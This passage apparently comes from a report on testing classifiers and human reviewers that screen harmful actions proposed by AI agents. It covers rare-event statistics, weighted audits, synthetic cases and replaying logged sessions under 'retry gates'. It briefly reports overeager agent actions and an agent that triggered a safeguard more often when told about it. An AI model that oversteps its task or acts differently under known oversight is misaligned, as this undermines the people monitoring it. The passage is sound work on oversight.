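Low precision may also make reviewers less reliable. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. He also mentions an old observation that guards used to false burglar alarms are more likely to be lax about a real one.

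Psychologists have studied a related problem, the low-prevalence effect, in tasks where people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

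*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that there was no target, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. In effect, they raised their threshold for reporting a target, which reduced false alarms but increased misses.

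For a reviewer, the relevant base rate is the precision of the queue. The classifier raises the share of harmful actions from 0.1% of all actions to 4.8% of the queue, which is within the 2% to 5% range used in most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues included. But their results may overstate the effect on the company's reviewers. Effects tended to be larger in smaller studies, a possible sign of publication bias. The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they were right, and reviewers seldom get that feedback. Judging a proposed payment or command also differs from searching an image.

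If reviewers missed 30% of harmful actions at the 1% setting, they would stop 35% of the expected loss instead of 50%, and the break-even precision would rise to about 0.48%. The 1% setting would still be better than the 0.1% setting, where even perfect reviewers could stop only 22%. But if reviewers refused only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the break-even precision would be about 2.5%. The lowest-scoring actions in the queue at the 1% setting have only a 1.5% chance of being harmful, so the company would save more with a shorter queue of about 5,800 actions.

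The effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven attempts, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting short periods with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. The company could try something similar by occasionally giving reviewers batches of known harmful actions, which would not run even if approved, and immediately telling them which ones they missed. Rewards may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although a target's frequency had a stronger influence than its reward.

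## Testing a classifier on few severe cases

Rare harm makes reviewers less reliable and classifiers harder to test. Only about three of the company's harmful actions a year cost more than $1 million. Loss recall and calibration in the top loss tier depend heavily on how the classifier scores such actions, but a year of logs contains almost no evidence about that.

### How many cases a test needs

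Suppose the company has collected ten severe harmful actions and the classifier flags eight of them. Recall in the test is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from 49% to 94%. The classifier might miss anywhere from about one in 17 severe actions to about half of them.

Even a perfect result proves less than it seems to. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of n cases without a miss is (1 − q)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

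upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same formula for side effects that no patient in a small trial experienced. The formula implies that the company would have to wait a long time for enough losses above $1 million to test the classifier.

| Claim to show with 95% confidence | Severe cases needed, without a miss | Time to collect them at three a year |
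|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10% | 29 | 10 years |
| Miss rate below 5% | 59 | 20 years |
| Miss rate below 1% | 299 | 100 years |

Showing that a classifier misses fewer than 5% of severe cases takes 59 test cases if it catches them all, and 93 if it misses one. With Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions, even a perfect score would have shown only that the miss rate was below 5.6%.

For large n, the upper limit is very close to 3/n. This is the rule of three, which drug-safety researchers use when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. It also applies to the probability that an action is harmful. If an action could lose $10 million, the company can skip a $20 review only if that probability is below 0.0002%. Showing this takes 1.5 million comparable actions without harm (3/0.000002), which would take 125 years to collect at 1,000 a month. Reviewing all 1,000 costs $20,000 a month, so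 the company should review them all, whatever their scores.

The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that when nobody has observed the event, the rule can suggest a higher frequency than the true one. After 3,000 harmless actions, the limit is still 0.1%. If a harmful action loses $10 million, that limit would imply an expected loss of $10,000 per action, though the true figure could be a few cents.

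The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, researchers who find no events should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. The rule further assumes that the observations are independent. One fault at Knight Capital produced over 4 million executions in 45 minutes. Likewise, 1.5 million harmless executions on an ordinary morning would mostly be repeated evidence about one configuration of the software.

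### Why loss totals are unstable

Measures in dollars need even more data than counts do. When losses have a finite variance, the typical error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. The variance is infinite if the tail index α is 2 or less. For α between 1 and 2, the typical error shrinks only in proportion to

n^(−(1 − 1/α)).

With the company's index of 1.2, the error shrinks as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, calculates how many observations from a Pareto distribution give an average as stable as that of 30 observations from a normal distribution. With an index of 3, the Pareto distribution needs 543 observations. With an index of about 1.14, which corresponds to the popular "80/20 rule", it needs over a billion more observations than the normal distribution.

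A better way of averaging cannot remove the problem. *Optimal Mean Estimation without a Variance* (Cherapanamjeri, Tripuraneni and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound on the error of every estimator, and at an index of 1.2 that bound also shrinks at roughly n^(−1/6). *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) finds the best possible constant in this kind of bound, but the rate stays the same. The company could do better by assuming that its losses follow an exact Pareto distribution, though real losses rarely do. One month's 1,000 losses would then put the mean between about $5,200 and $7,200, a range of one standard error either way.

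The average of a sample of heavy-tailed losses also tends to fall below the true mean. In large samples, the chance of this approaches 1/α, which is 83% here, so the company loses less than the expected $6 million in about five months out of six. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) fits a model to deaths in large wars, and the model's mean is three to four times the average in the data.

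A typical test set also tends to understate the share of losses that comes from the costliest actions. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (2014) shows that the top 1% of a sample tends to account for a smaller share of the total than the top 1% of the underlying distribution. As a result, a classifier that misses the costliest actions looks better in testing than it is.

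### How one event reverses a comparison

Loss recall is the ratio of two unstable totals. Suppose the company compares two classifiers, E and F, on a month with $4.7 million of losses, then adds a single $5 million outage that F flags and E misses.

| Test data | Loss recall of E | Loss recall of F |
|---|---|---|
| The month's losses | 70% | 60% |
| The same losses and the outage | 34% | 81% |

Under the company's assumptions, a loss of $5 million or more occurs about once every 27 months, so about two-thirds of one-year test sets contain none. A developer using one of those test sets would choose E. If the test set included the outage, the developer would choose F, but on very little evidence, because catching the only outage in the data is compatible with a recall as low as 5% for outages of that kind.

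This sensitivity to one event is typical of heavy tails. A very large total usually comes from one very large loss rather than many moderately large ones. In *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, Klar (2023) uses a version of this idea, the "principle of a single huge jump", to build a graph for checking whether data have a Pareto tail. The graph works even when the mean is infinite, unlike the common mean excess plot.

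The company can check its result by removing the largest loss and comparing the classifiers again. If their order changes, the company cannot tell from the data which is better. Developers can also cap each loss, which *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) mentions as one way to avoid infinite moments. A cap of $1 million makes the variance finite but leaves out 21% of the company's expected loss. That is harmless only if the system actually prevents larger losses, for instance with a payment limit.

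If the true index were below 1, as several estimates for cyber losses suggest, loss recall would not settle on a stable value, however much data the company collected.

### Misses that nobody sees

In the example so far, the company knows which of its past actions were harmful. In practice, reviewers check flagged actions, and nobody checks the rest unless something visibly goes wrong. Medical researchers call the resulting error partial verification bias. It occurs in studies of a new diagnostic test when only some patients, often those with positive results, also get the definitive test.

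In the normal example, with 10,000 reviews a month and an AUC of 0.95, the company's reviewers find about 490 harmful actions and the classifier misses about 510. If complaints and audits reveal only 60 of the missed actions, measured recall is 490 out of 550, or 89%, while true recall is 49%. The company will notice a $1 million outage without looking for it, but may not notice a leaked customer file or a slow fraud, so measured recall is likely to be most inflated for harms of that kind.

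In *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in simulated medical records. An algorithm flagged patients as likely to have a disease, and reviewers read the records of all flagged patients and a random sample of the others. When the researchers treated the reviewed patients as representative of all patients, they overestimated recall by 13 percentage points on average. Once they accounted for how they had chosen the records, the average error was about half a point.

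### A weighted audit, step by step

The company can use the same method on actions that have already run:

1. Count the harmful actions among those the classifier flagged, and add up the losses they would have caused.
2. Divide the unflagged actions into tiers by possible loss, before anyone looks at the outcomes.
3. Draw a random sample from each tier, with a higher sampling rate where more money is at stake.
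4. Investigate every sampled action.
5. Multiply each harmful action found, and its loss, by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the company samples one action in 200, each one found stands for 200.

Suppose reviewers stop 490 harmful actions that would have cost $1.9 million, and the audit of the 990,000 unflagged actions gives these results:

| Possible loss | Unflagged actions | Audited | Weight | Harmful actions found | Estimated misses | Losses found | Estimated missed loss |
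|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | 980,000 | 4,900 | 200 | 2 | 400 | $4,000 | $0.8 million |
| Above $10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 6 | 30 | $500,000 | $2.5 million |

Estimated count recall is 490/(490 + 430), or 53%, and estimated loss recall is 1.9/(1.9 + 3.3), or 37%. Without the weights, the same data would give a count recall of 98% and a loss recall of 79%.

The audit costs $138,000, so running it once a year would add about 6% to the company's review spending. The result is still quite uncertain, because the two harmful actions found in the lower tier are consistent with anywhere from about 50 to 1,450 misses there. That range alone puts count recall between 25% and 86%. If the sample had contained no harmful actions, the upper bound by the rule of three would still have been 600 misses in that tier.

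Sampling both tiers at the same rate would have been a mistake, because an audit of the same size would have covered only about 70 of the 10,000 actions with a high possible loss. About four in five such audits would have found none of the 30 misses. In the rest, each miss found would have added an average of about $12 million to the estimated loss.

Financial auditors avoid such jumps by making an item's chance of selection proportional to its dollar value, a practice described in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009). Let B_i be the most that action i could lose, B the sum over all unflagged actions, and n the size of the sample. If the chance of selection is n·B_i/B, then a loss L_i adds

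L_i · B/(n·B_i)

to the estimate, which is at most B/n because L_i cannot exceed B_i. With $400 million of unflagged payments and a sample of 2,000, every wholly fraudulent payment that auditors find adds $200,000, whether it was for $500 or $50,000. Auditors check every payment above $200,000. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, extend weighted sampling so that auditors can stop once they know the misstated share of the money accurately enough. The method needs a real upper limit on each loss, which a payment has and a server change usually lacks.

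Developers can also sample more heavily where they expect misses. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) describes a method that adjusts the sampling as labels arrive, for tasks where perhaps one case in a million is positive. Tang and colleagues tried a pilot sample, then sampled patients with higher predicted risk more heavily. This reduced the typical error by about 4% in simulations where the predictions were informative, but brought no consistent gain on real records of breast cancer recurrence. If the company's costliest actions receive low scores, the classifier's scores are a poor guide to misses, so it is safer to choose what to audit by possible loss.

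Every unflagged action must have a known, nonzero chance of being selected for the audit. If one department's actions never enter the pool, the audit cannot estimate how many harmful ones the classifier missed there. The auditors' verdicts must also be correct, which is hard to achieve when only eight of 6,900 audited actions are harmful, because people tend to overlook rare targets.

The cancer records suggest how much an audit's estimate is likely to vary. Reviewers had read every record, so Tang and colleagues knew that the algorithm found 63% of recurrences within three years. They then drew 500 audit samples of 125 unflagged patients each. The resulting estimates of that share averaged 66%, but the middle 95% of them ranged from 45% to 87%.

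### Test sets built by severity

Developers can collect a fixed number of cases at each level of loss and then weight the results, instead of waiting for a random sample to contain severe cases. In the next table, the shares come from the company's Pareto distribution and the test results are invented.

| Loss from the harmful action | Share of harmful actions | Share of expected loss | Flagged in the test |
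|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 93.7% | 37% | 95 of 100 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 5.9% | 23% | 90 of 100 |
| Above $100,000 | 0.4% | 40% | 50 of 100 |

Weighting each tier's recall by its share of actions gives a count recall of 95%, while weighting by its share of loss gives a loss recall of 76%. No single disaster determines the loss recall, because each case affects only the recall of its own tier. However, the estimate is now sensitive to the loss weights, which depend on the tail index. With a tail index of 1.1 instead of 1.2, the top tier would hold 63% of the expected loss, and loss recall would be 66%.

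The estimate carries over to real use if the cases in each tier resemble the harmful actions that the company's systems will propose, and if recall is about the same throughout the tier. The top tier is least likely to meet these conditions because it includes both $150,000 and $15 million mistakes, and collecting 100 real cases above $100,000 takes about two years.

### Synthetic cases

Developers can write severe cases or have a language model generate them instead of waiting for real ones. A synthetic test can reveal a weakness, but its miss rate applies to real cases only if the synthetic cases are as hard to recognise and include the same kinds of harm in similar proportions. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points out that a failure found with an approximate generator may belong to a group of cases that is rarer in reality than the auditor's threshold.

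Searching deliberately for failures has the same limitation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimizer can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones if it searches in the wrong place.

The company can partly check its synthetic cases by testing the classifier on both synthetic and real examples of less severe harms, since it has plenty of real ones. If the classifier catches 95% of synthetic refund errors but only 70% of real ones, it probably also catches a smaller share of real outages than of synthetic ones.

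### Replaying logged actions

When reviewers block an action, nobody learns what it would have done. Developers can find out by restoring a copy of the environment from that moment and running the action there. The same method can also show how an agent would behave under a different safeguard.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, tested the idea on agents that run commands in an isolated environment. They logged 7,200 sessions without a safeguard and used them to assess two "retry gates", which refuse a high-scoring command and let the agent try something else. For each session, they compared the old and new rules up to the first step where they differed. If the rules never differed, the log gives the outcome. If they did, the log cannot show how the agent would have responded to the refusal, so the researchers either bounded the outcome or restored the session at that step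 and ran the rest. In this study, harm means that the agent broke a stated policy.

| Share of sessions with harm | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Log and restored sessions | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers had decided beforehand to approve a gate only if they could show that harm was no higher than 25% and the agent still completed enough tasks. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. With the restored sessions, they rejected gate 1 and approved gate 2, as they would have done after the live test. If they had treated every refusal as the end of the session, they would have estimated harm under gate 1 at 24.5% and, taking that estimate at face value, approved the gate.

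With the log already available, the restored sessions used 15% as many agent calls as testing both gates live on all 7,200 tasks, and about half as many as the smallest live test that would reliably reach both decisions. Saving the environment before every risky step took 441 gigabytes.

The results carry over only if nothing except the safeguard changes and the agent does not behave differently because it expects the safeguard. Both conditions can fail. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent about a gate that ends the session at a risky step, it triggered the gate in 45% of sessions, compared with 38% when it was not told. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged sessions, so the old log could not be used to determine the outcome of any of them.

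The restored environment must also behave like the real one, and for rare harm this condition is severe. Let m be the share of sessions that the log leaves open, γ the largest error in the probability of any outcome after restoration, and ζ the gap between the true rate of harm and the limit the operator wants to prove. Zhao and colleagues show that if

m·γ ≥ ζ,

no number of restored runs can reliably prove that the limit holds. Gate 2 left 41% of sessions open and was about 8.5 percentage points below its limit, so γ could be as high as 20%. Suppose instead that the company wants to prove a rate below 0.0002%, the true rate is 0.0001%, and the log leaves 1% of actions open. Then γ must be below 0.01%. A copy that leaves out one outside service, such as a bank's payment system, could easily exceed that.

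Replay also cannot supply kinds of disaster missing from the log. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) adds a limited number of new runs in situations the logs cover poorly. In simulations, this greatly improved estimates of average performance, but the paper leaves estimates of the worst outcomes to future work.

### Extrapolating to rarer events

Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or rare observations, offers a way to estimate events beyond the range of the data. Jones and colleagues applied it to language models. For each prompt they measured the probability p that the model would produce a harmful output, which can be far below 1% and still matter when a model answers millions of prompts. They then converted it to a score:

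ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share that score above ψ falls roughly along a straight line as ψ rises. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it. For example, if the riskiest 1% of prompts each have at least a one in 1,000,000 chance of a harmful output, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in 100,000, the extended line gives about one in 3,000 for the riskiest 0.001%.

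Forecasts of the highest misuse risk among 90,000 prompts, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the misuse tests, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts, underestimated it in 72% of cases.

To apply this to its classifier, the company could run an agent many times on each of 1,000 tasks in an isolated environment and measure how often the agent attempts a destructive command that the classifier fails to flag. The forecast holds only if the tasks come from the same distribution as real ones and ten observations are enough to show the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the kind of prompt changes, and attackers may adapt their prompts. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, while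 the company would have to extrapolate by a factor of 12,000 to get from 1,000 tasks to its 12 million actions a year.

The company can extrapolate the size of losses in a similar way, by fitting a Pareto distribution to those above a threshold. It has about 48 losses above $100,000 a year. With an estimated index of 1.2, the fitted distribution predicts a loss above $10 million about once in five years. But with only 48 losses, the estimated index could be off by about 0.34 either way, so the true average time between such losses could be anywhere from about one year to 25. To estimate how many of them the classifier would miss, the company would have to fit a separate distribution to the losses it missed, and it has even fewer of those.
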